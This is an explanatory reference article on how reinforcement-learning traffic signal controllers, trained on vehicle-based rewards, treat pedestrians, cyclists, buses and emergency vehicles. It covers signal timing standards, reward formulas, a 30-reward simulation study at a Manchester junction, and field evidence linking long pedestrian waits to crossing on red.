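# Equitable treatment of pedestrians, cyclists, buses and emergency vehicles by learned traffic signal controllers

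## How traffic signals divide green time and how a controller learns to do it

A traffic signal lets conflicting streams of traffic take turns using a junction. While one stream has green, the others wait at red, so the signal's timing determines who waits and for how long. Engineers traditionally work out the timing in advance, as a plan or a set of rules. Since the 1990s, researchers have also trained controllers to set the timing by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. A learned controller gets its decision rule from this training rather than from an engineer. The training needs a score, called the reward, which most researchers compute from the queues, delays and trip times of motor vehicles. Pedestrians, cyclists, bus passengers and ambulance crews depend on the same signal, and how a learned controller treats them depends on whether the reward and the detectors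 take account of them, and on the fixed rules that engineers impose on the controller.

### Phases and cycles

A phase is a set of movements that get green together, such as northbound and southbound traffic going straight on. British engineers call it a stage. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets US signal standards in the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways* (MUTCD), which the states must adopt. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) defines a phase as including the yellow and red clearance that follow the green. The cycle length is the time a signal takes to serve all its phases once.

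Each phase has a minimum green, the shortest time the signal must stay green once the phase begins. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* bases this minimum on what drivers expect and on the time a waiting queue needs to clear. For side streets with light traffic, FHWA gives a usual range of 8 to 15 seconds.

Yellow then warns drivers that their green is ending. Often an all-red interval follows, which the manual calls the red clearance interval, when every approach faces red while the last vehicles leave the junction. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Highway Traffic Signals*, its edition of the manual's signal chapters, recommends 3 to 6 seconds of yellow and in most places no more than 6 seconds of red clearance. An engineer sets both durations. Within one timing plan, the yellow may not vary from cycle to cycle and the red clearance may not shrink, so a controller, learned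 or not, can adjust only the green.

Each phase change takes time away from green. If a change takes 4 seconds of yellow and 1 second of all-red, a junction with two phases spends 10 seconds of every cycle on changes. That is a sixth of a 60-second cycle but only a twelfth of a 120-second one, which is why long cycles can carry more vehicles on a crowded road. Long cycles also lengthen the wait for anyone who has just missed a green.

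*Signal Cycle Lengths*, from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), gives the example of a corridor timed for through traffic, where the main road gets 96 seconds of green and the side streets get 24. NACTO's alternative is a 60-second cycle with 36 seconds for the main road and 24 for the side streets. Side-street users get the same amount of green but wait through 36 seconds of main-road green instead of 96. Pedestrians crossing the main road usually walk during the side-street green, so they wait through the main-road green too. NACTO recommends cycles of 60 to 90 seconds in urban areas, but cautions that a short cycle may not leave enough time to cross a very wide street in one go.

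### Time to walk across

A pedestrian signal shows a walking figure during the walk interval, when people may step off the kerb. The pedestrian clearance time follows, giving people already in the road time to reach the other side. For most of that time, US signals show a flashing hand, a period known in the manual as the pedestrian change interval. The signal must then show a steady hand for at least 2 seconds before any conflicting vehicle gets a green light. The flashing and steady hands together must last at least as long as the calculated clearance time.

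At most junctions, pedestrians cross alongside the parallel traffic, and drivers turning across their path must give way. The alternative is an exclusive pedestrian phase, in which all vehicles stop and all crossings are green at once.

Take a junction of two ordinary streets, each 42 feet (about 13 metres) from kerb to kerb, with an exclusive pedestrian phase. Wisconsin DOT recommends a walk interval of at least 7 seconds and a clearance time based on a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second. The sum is short:

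- clearance time: 42 ÷ 3.5 = 12 seconds
- exclusive pedestrian phase: 7 + 12 = 19 seconds

Where no vehicles run alongside the crossing, the flashing hand should be about 4 seconds shorter than the clearance time. The 19 seconds then divide into 7 of walking figure, 8 of flashing hand and 4 of steady hand. The whole phase should also be long enough for a slower walker, moving at 3 feet per second, to get across from the push button, or from 6 feet behind the kerb where there is no button. In the example, a walker starting 6 feet back covers 48 feet in 16 seconds, which leaves 3 seconds to spare.

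Both values are current. Revision 1 of the manual took effect on March 5, 2026, and FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists only one technical correction to the rules on pedestrian intervals, about turning traffic. Both values carry less legal weight than people often assume. NACTO lists the 7-second walk interval as a requirement, but the manual classes it as "Guidance", a recommendation from which an engineer may depart with good reason. The manual also allows a walk interval as short as 4 seconds where pedestrian numbers and characteristics do not require 7. In the example, a 4-second interval would cut the phase to 16 seconds and eliminate the margin for slower walkers.

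Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), the California version of the same chapter, advises engineers to consider a slower walking speed of 2.8 feet per second for crossings that older or disabled people routinely use. The 42-foot crossing then needs 15 seconds of clearance, and the phase lengthens to 22 seconds.

When pedestrians cross in a phase of their own, the 19 seconds they need take up nearly a third of a 60-second cycle and about a fifth of a 90-second one, and no vehicle has a green during that time. Pedestrians still need those 19 seconds when they cross alongside traffic. A side-street green of 8 seconds may be enough for three cars, but someone who steps off at the end of a 7-second walk interval has only one second of green left, plus the yellow and the all-red, to finish a crossing that takes 12 seconds.

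### Control by written rules

The oldest way to run a signal is fixed-time control, which US engineers call pre-timed. The signal repeats the same cycle with the same green times, regardless of who arrives. FHWA notes that most such signals have several plans for different periods of the day. Where neighbouring signals work together, FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring* describes their coordination using three settings: the cycle length, the split (how the cycle is divided among the phases) and the offset (how far one signal's cycle lags behind its neighbour's, set so that a group of vehicles reaches each signal on green).

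Actuated control adds detectors, typically wire loops under the road surface and push buttons at the kerb. A call from a detector can start a phase. The controller then holds the green as long as vehicles keep arriving within a set number of seconds of each other, up to a maximum, and otherwise moves to the next phase. In a semi-actuated signal, only some phases work this way, often those of the side street. At many actuated signals, pedestrians get a walk interval only if someone presses the button.

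Adaptive control goes further, and recalculates the timings themselves as traffic changes. The two systems that dominate the field are SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, in use since 1975, and SCOOT, the Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique, which dates from the 1980s. Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, count 216 cities with SCATS and more than 350 with SCOOT, and over 60,000 junctions between them. The exact code is a trade secret, so their account is a reconstruction from documentation and earlier studies. At its centre is the degree of saturation, the share of a green that vehicles really used:

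DS = (g − W) / g

Here g is the green time and W is the part of it when more vehicles could have passed but did not. A 30-second green with 6 seconds wasted scores 0.8. The system uses these scores to make three adjustments. It shifts green time towards the phase with the most saturated lane. It lengthens the cycle when the score of the busiest lane in the network rises above about 0.925 and shortens it when that score falls below about 0.875, to keep the score near 0.9. It also resets the offsets to favour the most congested stretch of road.

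SCOOT and SCATS adjust signal timings using fixed rules that engineers wrote, so they do not learn. Researchers often class reinforcement learning as adaptive control too, so a city that announces "adaptive" signals may mean either kind of system. Rule-based systems can also neglect pedestrians. The degree of saturation measures vehicle traffic, and NACTO warns that adaptive control can lengthen cycles and make conditions worse for people who are not driving.

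### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies what the controller can observe, what it can do and how to score the result. An algorithm, rather than a person, then finds a rule for changing the lights by searching for one that scores well. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) describes the standard form of this process as a loop that repeats every few seconds.

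The loop begins with the state, a list of numbers that describes the junction. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 26 years of research to show what researchers usually include in it. Queue length is the most common, at 38%, followed by the current phase (11%), the number of vehicles (10%), and vehicles' positions and speeds (6% each). On a real street these numbers come from detectors, which never give the controller a complete view of the junction.

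In 62% of the work, the controller's action is to pick the next phase and how long it lasts. In the simplest version, it chooses every few seconds whether to extend the current green or switch. Another 32% keeps a cycle and lets the controller vary the split, the order of phases or the cycle length.

Traffic then moves, and the controller receives its reward. The reward is again most often based on queue length (30%), followed by vehicle delay (13%). Because the controller maximises its reward and the aim is short queues, designers usually make the queue length negative, so eleven queued vehicles give a reward of −11.

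What training produces is a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action. The best policy is not the one that grabs the highest reward at every step, because a green that clears one queue now may send the vehicles into a jam a minute later. Many algorithms deal with this by estimating a value Q for each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The reward for the coming step is r, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest Q.

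Suppose the controller at the example junction decides every 5 seconds. Nine cars are queuing on the north–south street, which has green, and four on the east–west street. The controller can hold the green, switch streets or start the 19-second pedestrian phase. It holds, and 5 seconds later the queues are five and six, so the reward is −11. Say its estimate for holding was −100, its best estimate for the new state is −90, and γ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted future value is −11 + 0.9 × (−90) = −92, which is better than the estimate, so the algorithm moves the estimate a small way from −100 towards −92. The estimates settle over many thousands of these corrections. Early in training, the controller often tries actions at random to find out what they lead to. Early researchers kept the estimates in a table, with one entry for each state and action. Since the 2010s a neural network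 has usually replaced the table, because real junctions have far too many states to list.

The discount factor γ strongly affects how much future waiting counts in a controller's decisions. With 5-second steps and γ at 0.9, a queue one minute from now counts for 28% as much as the same queue now, and a queue five minutes from now for about 0.2%. With γ at 0.99, the shares are 89% and 55%. A controller with a low γ therefore has little incentive to address problems that build up slowly.

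### Training in a simulator

This training takes far more trial and error than a city could tolerate on its streets, where a half-trained controller would cause jams or worse, so researchers use traffic simulators. A widely used one is SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), an open-source program that began at the German Aerospace Center. SUMO is a microscopic simulator, which means it moves each vehicle individually, using a model of how drivers follow the car in front. Macroscopic simulators instead treat traffic as a continuous flow. During training, SUMO advances the simulated street by a few seconds, the controller reads the simulated detectors and picks an action, SUMO changes the lights, and the researcher's code calculates the reward. This cycle can repeat for thousands of simulated hours. To train several junctions at once, researchers usually give each its own controller, which must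 then handle the traffic released by neighbouring junctions.

How well a policy works on the street depends on the traffic it was trained on. Chen and colleagues point out that most simulations in this field assume cars of one size with the same free-flow speed. If the researcher adds no pedestrians, the policy is not trained to handle them, and good results in the simulator don't show how long people would wait at the kerb. Even a careful simulation differs from the real junction, which researchers call the reality gap. One remedy is to vary the simulated sensors at random so that the policy does not rely on perfect readings. As of 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no learned controller in use on a street, so the research up to then rests on simulation.

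### Priority, preemption and equal treatment

Signals of every kind can give certain vehicles priority or preemption. Priority adjusts the timing within normal operation, for example by holding a green a few seconds longer for a late bus. Preemption interrupts normal operation and puts the signal into a special mode, typically for a train, a boat or an emergency vehicle. When requests conflict, Wisconsin DOT recommends serving trains first, then boats, then fire engines and ambulances, then police cars, then light rail, and buses last.

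Neither priority nor preemption may shorten the yellow. Priority also may not shorten the pedestrian change interval or cut the walk interval below the time the manual describes, but preemption may shorten or omit both pedestrian intervals. At the example junction, a bus has to wait once the 19-second phase has begun, whereas a fire engine can end it while people are still in the road. Priority may, however, skip an exclusive pedestrian phase entirely to help a bus, and the people at the kerb then wait for the next one.

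A learned controller with a vehicle-based reward counts every vehicle as one, however many people it carries, and leaves out pedestrians unless its designers add them. If ten cars carrying only their drivers wait on one street, a bus with 40 people waits on the other, and 20 people wait at the kerb, the three groups get weights of 10, 1 and 0. Counting people instead would give them weights of 10, 40 and 20.

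## How rewards based on vehicle queues and delay neglect everyone else

The reward formula that researchers choose gives ten cars a weight of 10, a full bus a weight of 1 and 20 people at the kerb a weight of 0. The common formulas measure different things, but they treat pedestrians, bus passengers and ambulance crews in much the same way.

### What each formula counts

Most rewards use one or more of five measures. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, write out four of them, each with a term for vehicles and one for pedestrians. The vehicle terms are the usual ones:

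- Queue length: R = −Σ q, where q is the number of vehicles queuing in a lane and the sum runs over all lanes.
- Waiting time: R = −Σ τ, where τ is the time a vehicle has spent queuing and the sum runs over all vehicles.
- Delay: R = −Σ δ(1 − s/s_max), where s is a vehicle's speed, s_max is the speed limit and δ is the length of a time step. The sum runs over all vehicles and steps. A stationary vehicle loses a full second every second, and one moving at half the speed limit loses half a second.
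- Throughput: R = the number of vehicles that have cleared the junction since the last decision.

The fifth measure, pressure, compares the traffic waiting to make a movement with the traffic already on the road ahead. Liu, Gayah and Levin (2024), in *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues*, give the version for vehicles:

w = x − Σ r_k x_k

Here x is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement, x_k is the number waiting to make movement k at the next junction, and r_k is the share of the traffic that will go that way. If ten cars are waiting and the sum for the road ahead is four, the pressure is six. Max-pressure control, which Liu and his co-authors study, gives green at each step to the phase that can release the most pressure, and it does not learn. Researchers who train controllers use the negative of the junction's pressure as a reward.

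The table below applies the vehicle terms to road users who have each waited at a red light for 30 seconds. The throughput values are what they add once they get through the junction, and the pressure values are for an empty road ahead.

| Reward | Pedestrian | Cyclist in a traffic lane | Bus with 40 people | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Waiting time | 0 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
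| Delay | 0 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Throughput | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Pressure | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The cyclist's figures hold only if the detectors register bicycles. Cyclists on a separate track without detectors are left out of the reward, as pedestrians are. The delay formula also counts 0.64 seconds of delay for every second that someone cycles unobstructed at 18 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit, and no signal timing can recover that loss.

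A reward that averages delay over vehicles gives a bus no more weight than a car. In *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2024), the reward for general traffic at two neighbouring junctions starts from the mean delay of all n vehicles, so a bus has a weight of 1/n. The researchers added penalties for long side-street queues and for ending a green while many vehicles were still waiting, and a bonus for good coordination between the two signals. None of these terms depends on how many people a vehicle carries.

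Changing a reward to improve average travel time can slow down an ambulance. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) describes EMVLight, a system of learned controllers designed to clear a path for emergency vehicles. On a simulated grid of 25 junctions in Hangzhou, the researchers redefined pressure in the reward as a sum over lanes instead of an average. Average travel time fell slightly, but the emergency vehicle's travel time rose by 15%. *VLMLight*, a 2025 system, instead uses a learned policy only for routine traffic and handles critical cases with a separate branch built on language models. In simulation, this cut emergency vehicles' waits by up to 65% compared with learned controllers working alone, while routine performance fell by less than 1%.

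### How a crossing ends up without a green

How badly a vehicle-based reward serves pedestrians depends on how they cross. Chen and colleagues point out that many researchers implicitly assume pedestrians cross at the same time as the parallel traffic. A controller that switches often may then serve them quite well, even though its reward ignores them. This fails when the side street is empty. People waiting to cross the main road don't affect the reward, so the controller has no incentive to stop traffic for them.

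An exclusive pedestrian phase fares worse because it can only lower a vehicle-based reward. A well-trained controller will therefore never choose the phase unless engineers force it to.

An experiment with vehicles illustrates what happens to road users whom the reward leaves out. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the controller's reward penalizes vehicles' waiting time and queue length. Removing the waiting-time penalty raised average vehicle delay by 10.3%. Removing both penalties raised it to more than 1.5 times the delay under a fixed-time signal, which was 49 seconds per vehicle. Without any measure of congestion, the controller had no useful basis for dividing the green time. Any vehicle-based reward likewise gives a controller no useful basis for allocating green time to pedestrians who have their own phase.

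### How common vehicle-based rewards are

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several junctions at once. Only two included pedestrians in the reward. Queue length was the most common measure. Twelve papers used it alone, and another five combined it with vehicles' waiting time. Even the most complex vehicle-based rewards, with six components each, had no term for pedestrians.

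The first of the two exceptions, from 2020, combines six factors. Four measure vehicles, one describes the state of the lights and one is pedestrians' waiting time. The second, from 2025, counts delayed travellers, whether they are in cars, on public transport or on foot. It shares its lead author with the review, so only one of the 43 papers by other teams is an exception.

Zhang and his co-authors chose papers from well-regarded journals and conferences and left out work on single junctions, so two in 44 is not an estimate for the whole field. Other counts are also low, however. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026), a companion paper, extends the list to 45 papers and still finds two. An earlier review, which Chen and colleagues cite, covered 160 papers on learned signal control. Three of them accounted for vehicles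 other than private ones, and one for pedestrians.

*HumanLight* (2023) says that the vast majority of leading studies in the field optimise at the level of vehicles and neglect other modes. Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeCoR*, still called learned signal control "predominantly vehicle-centric".

Convenience probably explains part of this. Loop detectors have counted vehicles for decades, the standard simulators handle cars well, and a new algorithm is easiest to compare with older ones on the measures already in use. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton add that modelling pedestrians makes learning considerably harder, and that researchers often dismiss pedestrians as unimportant or leave them for future work.

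### What a pedestrian phase costs

A simple calculation shows how strongly the count of pedestrians affects the best timing. The example is this reference's own and comes from no study. Suppose 2,117 vehicles an hour reach a junction, or 0.588 a second, and five cars are queuing when the 19-second exclusive pedestrian phase from the earlier example begins. The five cars wait for the full 19 seconds. Others arrive steadily during the phase and wait for half of it on average. The phase therefore costs

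K = 5 × 19 + ½ × 0.588 × 19² = 95 + 106 = 201 vehicle-seconds

If the controller runs the phase every T seconds, vehicles lose K/T seconds per second. If pedestrians arrive at a rate of r per second, each waits T/2 on average, so together they lose rT/2 seconds per second:

cost per second = K/T + rT/2

A longer interval saves time for vehicles and costs pedestrians time. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at

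T = √(2K/r)

The optimal interval between pedestrian phases is about 155 seconds with one pedestrian a minute and about 49 seconds with ten. If the reward leaves pedestrians out, only the K/T term remains. This term keeps falling as T grows, so the optimal choice is never to run the phase.

The calculation ignores the time the queue needs to clear after the phase, and the yellow and all-red before it, so the true delay to vehicles is greater and the best interval is longer. It also holds K constant, although a good controller would wait for a gap in traffic, when the phase delays vehicles less.

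Even so, the formula shows that counting everyone equally doesn't guarantee short waits. At a quiet crossing, someone who has just missed the green would wait two and a half minutes even with the total as low as possible. Limiting such waits takes a different kind of rule. The same problem arises between cars on a main road and cars on a side road.

The formula also shows why designers may need large mode weights. If each second of pedestrian waiting counts m times as much as a second of vehicle waiting, the best interval becomes √(2K/(mr)). Because of the square root, a weight of 19 shortens the interval only by a factor of 4.4, from 155 seconds to 36.

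### Thirty rewards at a Manchester junction

In 2020, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton tested 30 rewards, all of which included pedestrians. They built a SUMO model of a real junction in Greater Manchester with four arms, six incoming lanes and four crossings. They took the traffic levels, including the peak flow of 2,117 vehicles an hour in the example above, from three and a half months of camera-based sensor data.

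The learned controller could choose between a north–south phase, an east–west phase and an exclusive pedestrian phase. Once the minimum green had passed, it chose every 0.6 seconds whether to extend the current phase or switch to another. Simulated signal equipment enforced the minimum greens and the clearance times between phases but set no limit on extensions, so a pedestrian phase ran only if the controller selected it.

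Each reward had the same structure:

R = a × (vehicle reward) + b × (pedestrian reward), with a + b = 1

The researchers tried equal weights for every measure. For waiting time, delay and throughput, which were sensitive to the ratio of pedestrians to vehicles, they also tried giving pedestrians 80% and 95% of the weight. They trained ten copies of the controller per reward, each on 1,500 simulated half-hours, then ran the best performers 100 times each at normal, peak and over-saturated traffic levels.

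For comparison, they also ran two controllers that do not learn. One gives green to the longest queue, and the other, System D, is a common British form of actuated control. The table shows some of the average waits in seconds.

| Controller | Pedestrian weight | Vehicles, normal traffic | Pedestrians, normal traffic | Pedestrians, peak traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay reward | 50% | 6.4 | 850 | 850 |
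| Delay reward | 80% | 8.4 | 47 | 79 |
| Delay reward | 95% | 7.9 | 26 | 30 |
| Waiting-time reward | 50% | 7.8 | 41 | 110 |
| Waiting-time reward | 95% | 8.3 | 19 | 19 |
| Throughput reward | 50% | 18.7 | 24 | 26 |
| Throughput reward | 95% | 26.3 | 101 | 131 |
| Queue reward | 50% | 7.9 | 16.5 | 18 |
| Average-speed reward | 50% | 7.9 | 15 | 15 |
| Longest queue first | none | 6.9 | 196 | 397 |
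| System D | none | 10.6 | 38 | 52 |

With the equal-weight delay reward, vehicles waited 6.4 seconds in normal traffic, the shortest wait under any controller, while pedestrians waited about 850 seconds, or 14 minutes. Each run lasted 1,800 seconds. If people arrived evenly and the crossing never turned green, their average wait by the end would be 900 seconds, so 850 is close to no service. The pedestrian figure is also identical at all three traffic levels, as expected if the controller had stopped serving the crossing. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton write that such controllers served pedestrians "rarely, if ever".

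Vehicles gained very little from this. Raising the pedestrian weight to 95% cut the average pedestrian wait by more than 820 seconds and lengthened the average vehicle wait by about 1.5 seconds. In normal traffic, about 857 vehicles arrive during a half-hour run, so together they lost about 1,300 seconds, which is less than twice the average pedestrian's saving.

The controllers that do not learn also had problems. The longest-queue rule starts a pedestrian phase only when more pedestrians are waiting at a crossing than vehicles in any lane, which seldom happens in heavy traffic. System D extends the green by 1.5 seconds whenever it detects another vehicle, so steady traffic keeps postponing the pedestrian phase.

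### Why adding pedestrians was not enough

The equal-weight delay reward counted a second of pedestrian waiting the same as a second of vehicle delay, yet the trained policy ignored pedestrians. Training settled on this policy even though it performed badly on everyone's total waiting time, so the reward failed both as a guide for learning and as a statement of priorities.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton offer several explanations. The delay reward mixes two measures. It scores vehicles by how far their speed falls below the limit, but it scores pedestrians by their time in the queue because the sensors detected only whether any were waiting. Delay and waiting time also keep growing while someone waits, so the size of the reward depends on what happened long before the latest decision, whereas a queue count or average speed describes the junction only at the time of the decision.

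The controller's inputs probably made this worse. They showed which parts of the lanes had been occupied over the previous 12 seconds and whether someone had pressed the crossing button in that time. A person who had waited for 20 seconds therefore produced the same inputs as one who had waited for ten minutes, although the penalty for the second was 30 times as large. Given these inputs, much of the penalty would have seemed to vary at random, which makes it hard for the controller to learn that a pedestrian phase would remove it.

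A short planning horizon may also have contributed. The discount factor γ was 0.8, so while the controller was extending a green, a reward ten decisions (6 seconds) away counted for only 11% of its value. But all 30 reward functions used the same discount factor and the same inputs, and some of them served pedestrians well. The discount factor and the inputs can therefore explain the failure only in combination with a reward that accumulates over time.

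Extra weight on pedestrians solved the problem for some reward formulas but not others. Under the waiting-time reward, a weight of 95% cut the pedestrian wait to about 19 seconds in both normal and peak traffic. Under the throughput reward, the same weight raised it from 24 seconds to 101. A weight that seems adequate in normal traffic may also fail in the rush hour. One variant of the delay reward divided the penalty by an estimate of traffic demand, to avoid penalizing the controller for congestion it could not prevent. With a pedestrian weight of 95%, that variant left people waiting 49 seconds in normal traffic, 181 at peak and 425 in over-saturated conditions.

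The queue and average-speed rewards needed no tuning. The queue reward adds up the vehicle and pedestrian queues at a single moment, so the penalty doesn't increase with how long anyone has waited. Pedestrians waited 16.5 seconds under the queue reward, compared with 26 seconds under the delay reward with the 95% weight, and the two rewards performed equally well for vehicles.

The average-speed reward goes further and puts both modes on the same scale. Its vehicle term is the average speed as a share of the limit, from 0 to 1. Its pedestrian term is the number of people waiting, or their total waiting time, divided by a chosen maximum and capped at 1. Fifty cars therefore cannot outweigh the pedestrian term by number alone. The paper prints the pedestrian term with a plus sign, which would reward waiting, but the short waits make sense only if the term is a penalty. This reward still involves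 a value judgement, because whoever sets the maximum also decides how much each waiting person counts.

Equal weights can also favour pedestrians too much. Liu and colleagues added a pedestrian term to max-pressure control, which multiplies each movement's pressure by the number of road users who can pass in one time step. Many more people can walk over a crossing in that time than cars can drive through a lane, so equal weights would give pedestrians too much green, and vehicles, especially those turning left, could face very long delays. Liu and colleagues therefore set the pedestrian weight below 1. The delay reward in Manchester needed a pedestrian weight 19 times the vehicle weight, so mode weights are hard to interpret without the formula and units they multiply.

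The Manchester results cover one junction and one learning method, the deep Q-network, and Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton caution that the results may not apply to other methods. The published waits all come from simulation, though the model has realistic sensors and constraints. The researchers also report that some of these controllers later controlled real traffic at the junction. Chen and colleagues seem to have missed this deployment when they wrote in 2022 that there had been none.

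### Newer evidence on pedestrians' waits

Papers with vehicle-based rewards usually report only vehicle results, so the neglect does not show up in their findings. The 2026 experiment with the two congestion penalties, for example, reports vehicle delay and queue length. Few studies therefore directly measure how long pedestrians wait under a controller trained only on vehicles. Most of the newer evidence is indirect, comparing a controller that counts pedestrians with some other signal.

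Zhang, Nassir and their co-authors simulated three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. In moderate off-peak traffic, pedestrians waited an average of 317 seconds under fixed-time plans that the researchers had calculated from vehicle volumes alone, and 77 seconds under a learned controller whose reward counted delayed people. The average delay per vehicle also fell, from 166 seconds to 98. In the rush hour, the average pedestrian wait fell from 304 seconds to 72. The fixed plans were not learned, so the comparison shows the harm of planning around vehicles, whether or not a learned controller does it. It does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the learned controller could also respond to traffic as it changed.

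*Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation of another Melbourne junction to compare learned controllers with an actuated signal designed to reduce only vehicle delay. One of the learned controllers had a reward that added up vehicle and pedestrian delay. The table shows how total delay under that controller differed from that under the actuated signal.

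| Traffic pattern | Pedestrian delay | Vehicle delay |
|---|---|---|
| Peak hour | −33% | +5% |
| Moderate traffic | −31% | −17% |
| Heavy flow towards one corner | −35% | +8% |
| Heavy flow away from one corner | −32% | −6% |

Pedestrian waits fell by about a third in all four patterns, and vehicles also benefited in two of them. About 1,376 people crossed at peak hour, which implies that the average wait fell from roughly 42 seconds to 28. These figures understate how poorly the actuated signal served pedestrians, because the simulated pedestrians could cross on red when they grew impatient, which shortened their recorded waits. When the researchers made all pedestrians obey the signal, total pedestrian delay under actuated control was 29% higher.

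Where many people walk and few drive, the gains can be larger. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller trained on both pedestrians and vehicles along a street with several mid-block crossings. Pedestrians waited an average of 2.1 seconds, compared with 5.9 seconds under fixed-time signals, and no longer than they would have waited at crossings without signals. Poudel and colleagues trained a controller for a 750-metre campus street with 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles an hour. It cut waits by 79% for pedestrians and 65% for vehicles compared with fixed-time signals. Stopping traffic causes little delay when there are so few vehicles, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen on a busy main road.

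Leaving pedestrians out of the reward can also slow the vehicles it is supposed to help. Drivers turning right must give way to people on the crossing, so fewer of them get through a green than a vehicle-only model predicts. Liu and colleagues found in simulation that the original max-pressure rule, which ignores this, caused high vehicle delays. Their version reduces the expected flow of turning vehicles according to how many pedestrians are crossing, and lowered the total delay per person at several levels of traffic.

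Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *VPLight* that methods built only around vehicle flow perform poorly where vehicles and pedestrians mix. Their learned controller, which models how pedestrians move, outperformed the leading earlier methods by up to 44%. It also uses a new way for junctions to exchange information, so the pedestrian model may account for only part of that improvement.

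## What long waits and short crossing times do to pedestrians

A signal can harm pedestrians even when it works as designed. If the wait is long, some people cross on red. If the crossing time is short, people who start crossing on the walk signal may still be in the road when conflicting traffic gets a green. The field evidence on both problems comes from conventional signals.

### How the cycle length sets the wait

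Where a crossing gets one walk interval per cycle, engineers estimate the average wait with a standard formula:

d = (C − g)² / 2C

C is the cycle length and g is the effective walk time, the part of the cycle in which people can set off. If people arrive evenly, a share (C − g)/C of them arrive when they can't set off, and they wait (C − g)/2 on average. Multiplying the share by this wait gives d, the average wait across all pedestrians.

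By convention, the effective walk time is the walk interval plus 4 seconds, because many people still set off as the hand starts to flash. A 7-second walk interval therefore gives 11 seconds:

- 60-second cycle: 49² ÷ 120 = 20 seconds
- 120-second cycle: 109² ÷ 240 = 50 seconds

A pedestrian who has just missed the walk signal waits 49 seconds in the short cycle and 109 seconds in the long, 120-second cycle. Lengthening the walk signal reduces waiting less than shortening the cycle does. With 10 more seconds of walk, the average wait in the long cycle is still 41 seconds.

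The formula assumes that the walk interval comes at regular intervals, but a learned controller that picks phases freely may run it at uneven ones. More people then arrive in the long gaps than in the short ones, which raises the average wait. Suppose a crossing gets two walks in two minutes. The average wait is 20 seconds if both gaps between walks last 49 seconds, but 27.5 seconds if one lasts 19 seconds and the other 79. A learned controller can therefore serve a crossing as often as a fixed-time signal does and still make people wait longer.

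Engineers often don't see figures for pedestrian delay. In *Signal timing for pedestrians and bicyclists*, the consultancy Kittelson warns that the usual timing software does not calculate them. A junction can then look good, with an average vehicle delay of 20 seconds, while pedestrians crossing the main road wait 80 seconds. Kittelson staff co-wrote the main US guidebook on the subject, the National Academies' *Traffic Signal Control Strategies for Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (NCHRP Research Report 969, 2022).

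The Highway Capacity Manual, the standard US reference on how well roads serve their users, associates delays above 30 seconds with frustration and risk-taking, according to *Improving Walkability Through Control Strategies at Signalized Intersections* (Kothuri, Kading and colleagues, 2017). Kittelson cites an older edition, which predicts very high non-compliance once the average delay passes 60 seconds. With an effective walk time of 11 seconds, the average delay passes 30 seconds at a signal cycle of about 80 seconds, and 60 seconds at a cycle of about 141 seconds.

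### Waiting and crossing on red

Evidence from two Canadian cities supports the 30-second figure. *Distractions or long waits?* (Miladi, Waygood and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,711 pedestrians observed at 24 junctions in Montreal and Quebec City in 2019 and 2020. The observers also timed the waits of people who obeyed the signal, and the averages ranged from 7 seconds at one junction to 99 seconds at two others.

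Where the wait was under 30 seconds, the odds that a pedestrian started to cross on red were 0.26 times as high as elsewhere, and the odds of making the whole crossing on red were 0.09 times as high. Both figures account for differences such as the number of lanes, the speed limit and the pedestrian's age and sex. These are ratios of odds, not probabilities, so an odds ratio of 0.26 would lower the share of pedestrians who started on red in Quebec City from 29% to about 10%.

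These results show only a correlation, because nobody changed the signal timings to test their effect on pedestrians. Junctions with long waits may differ from the rest in ways that the researchers did not measure. The analysis also treats the pedestrians as independent of each other, although they crossed at only 24 junctions, so the results are less precise than they look. Some of the adjusted figures are hard to believe. The odds of finishing on red after starting on green are 28 times as high in Quebec City as in Montreal, although the raw shares are 8% and 9%. The finding on waits is more credible because it agrees with earlier studies that Miladi and colleagues cite.

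*Pedestrian Traffic Signal Violations* (Singleton, Mekker and Boyer, 2023), a study in Utah, seems to contradict this finding. It analysed video of 5,589 crossings at 47 crosswalks. In 22% of them, people started on the steady hand, and they were less likely to do so the longer they had waited. The researchers suggest that people who are willing to cross on red leave early, so those with long waits are mostly people who would have obeyed the signal anyway. A person's wait is partly a result of the choice to cross on red, so it can't show what causes that choice. The Canadian study avoids this problem because it compares junctions by the wait of people who obeyed the signal.

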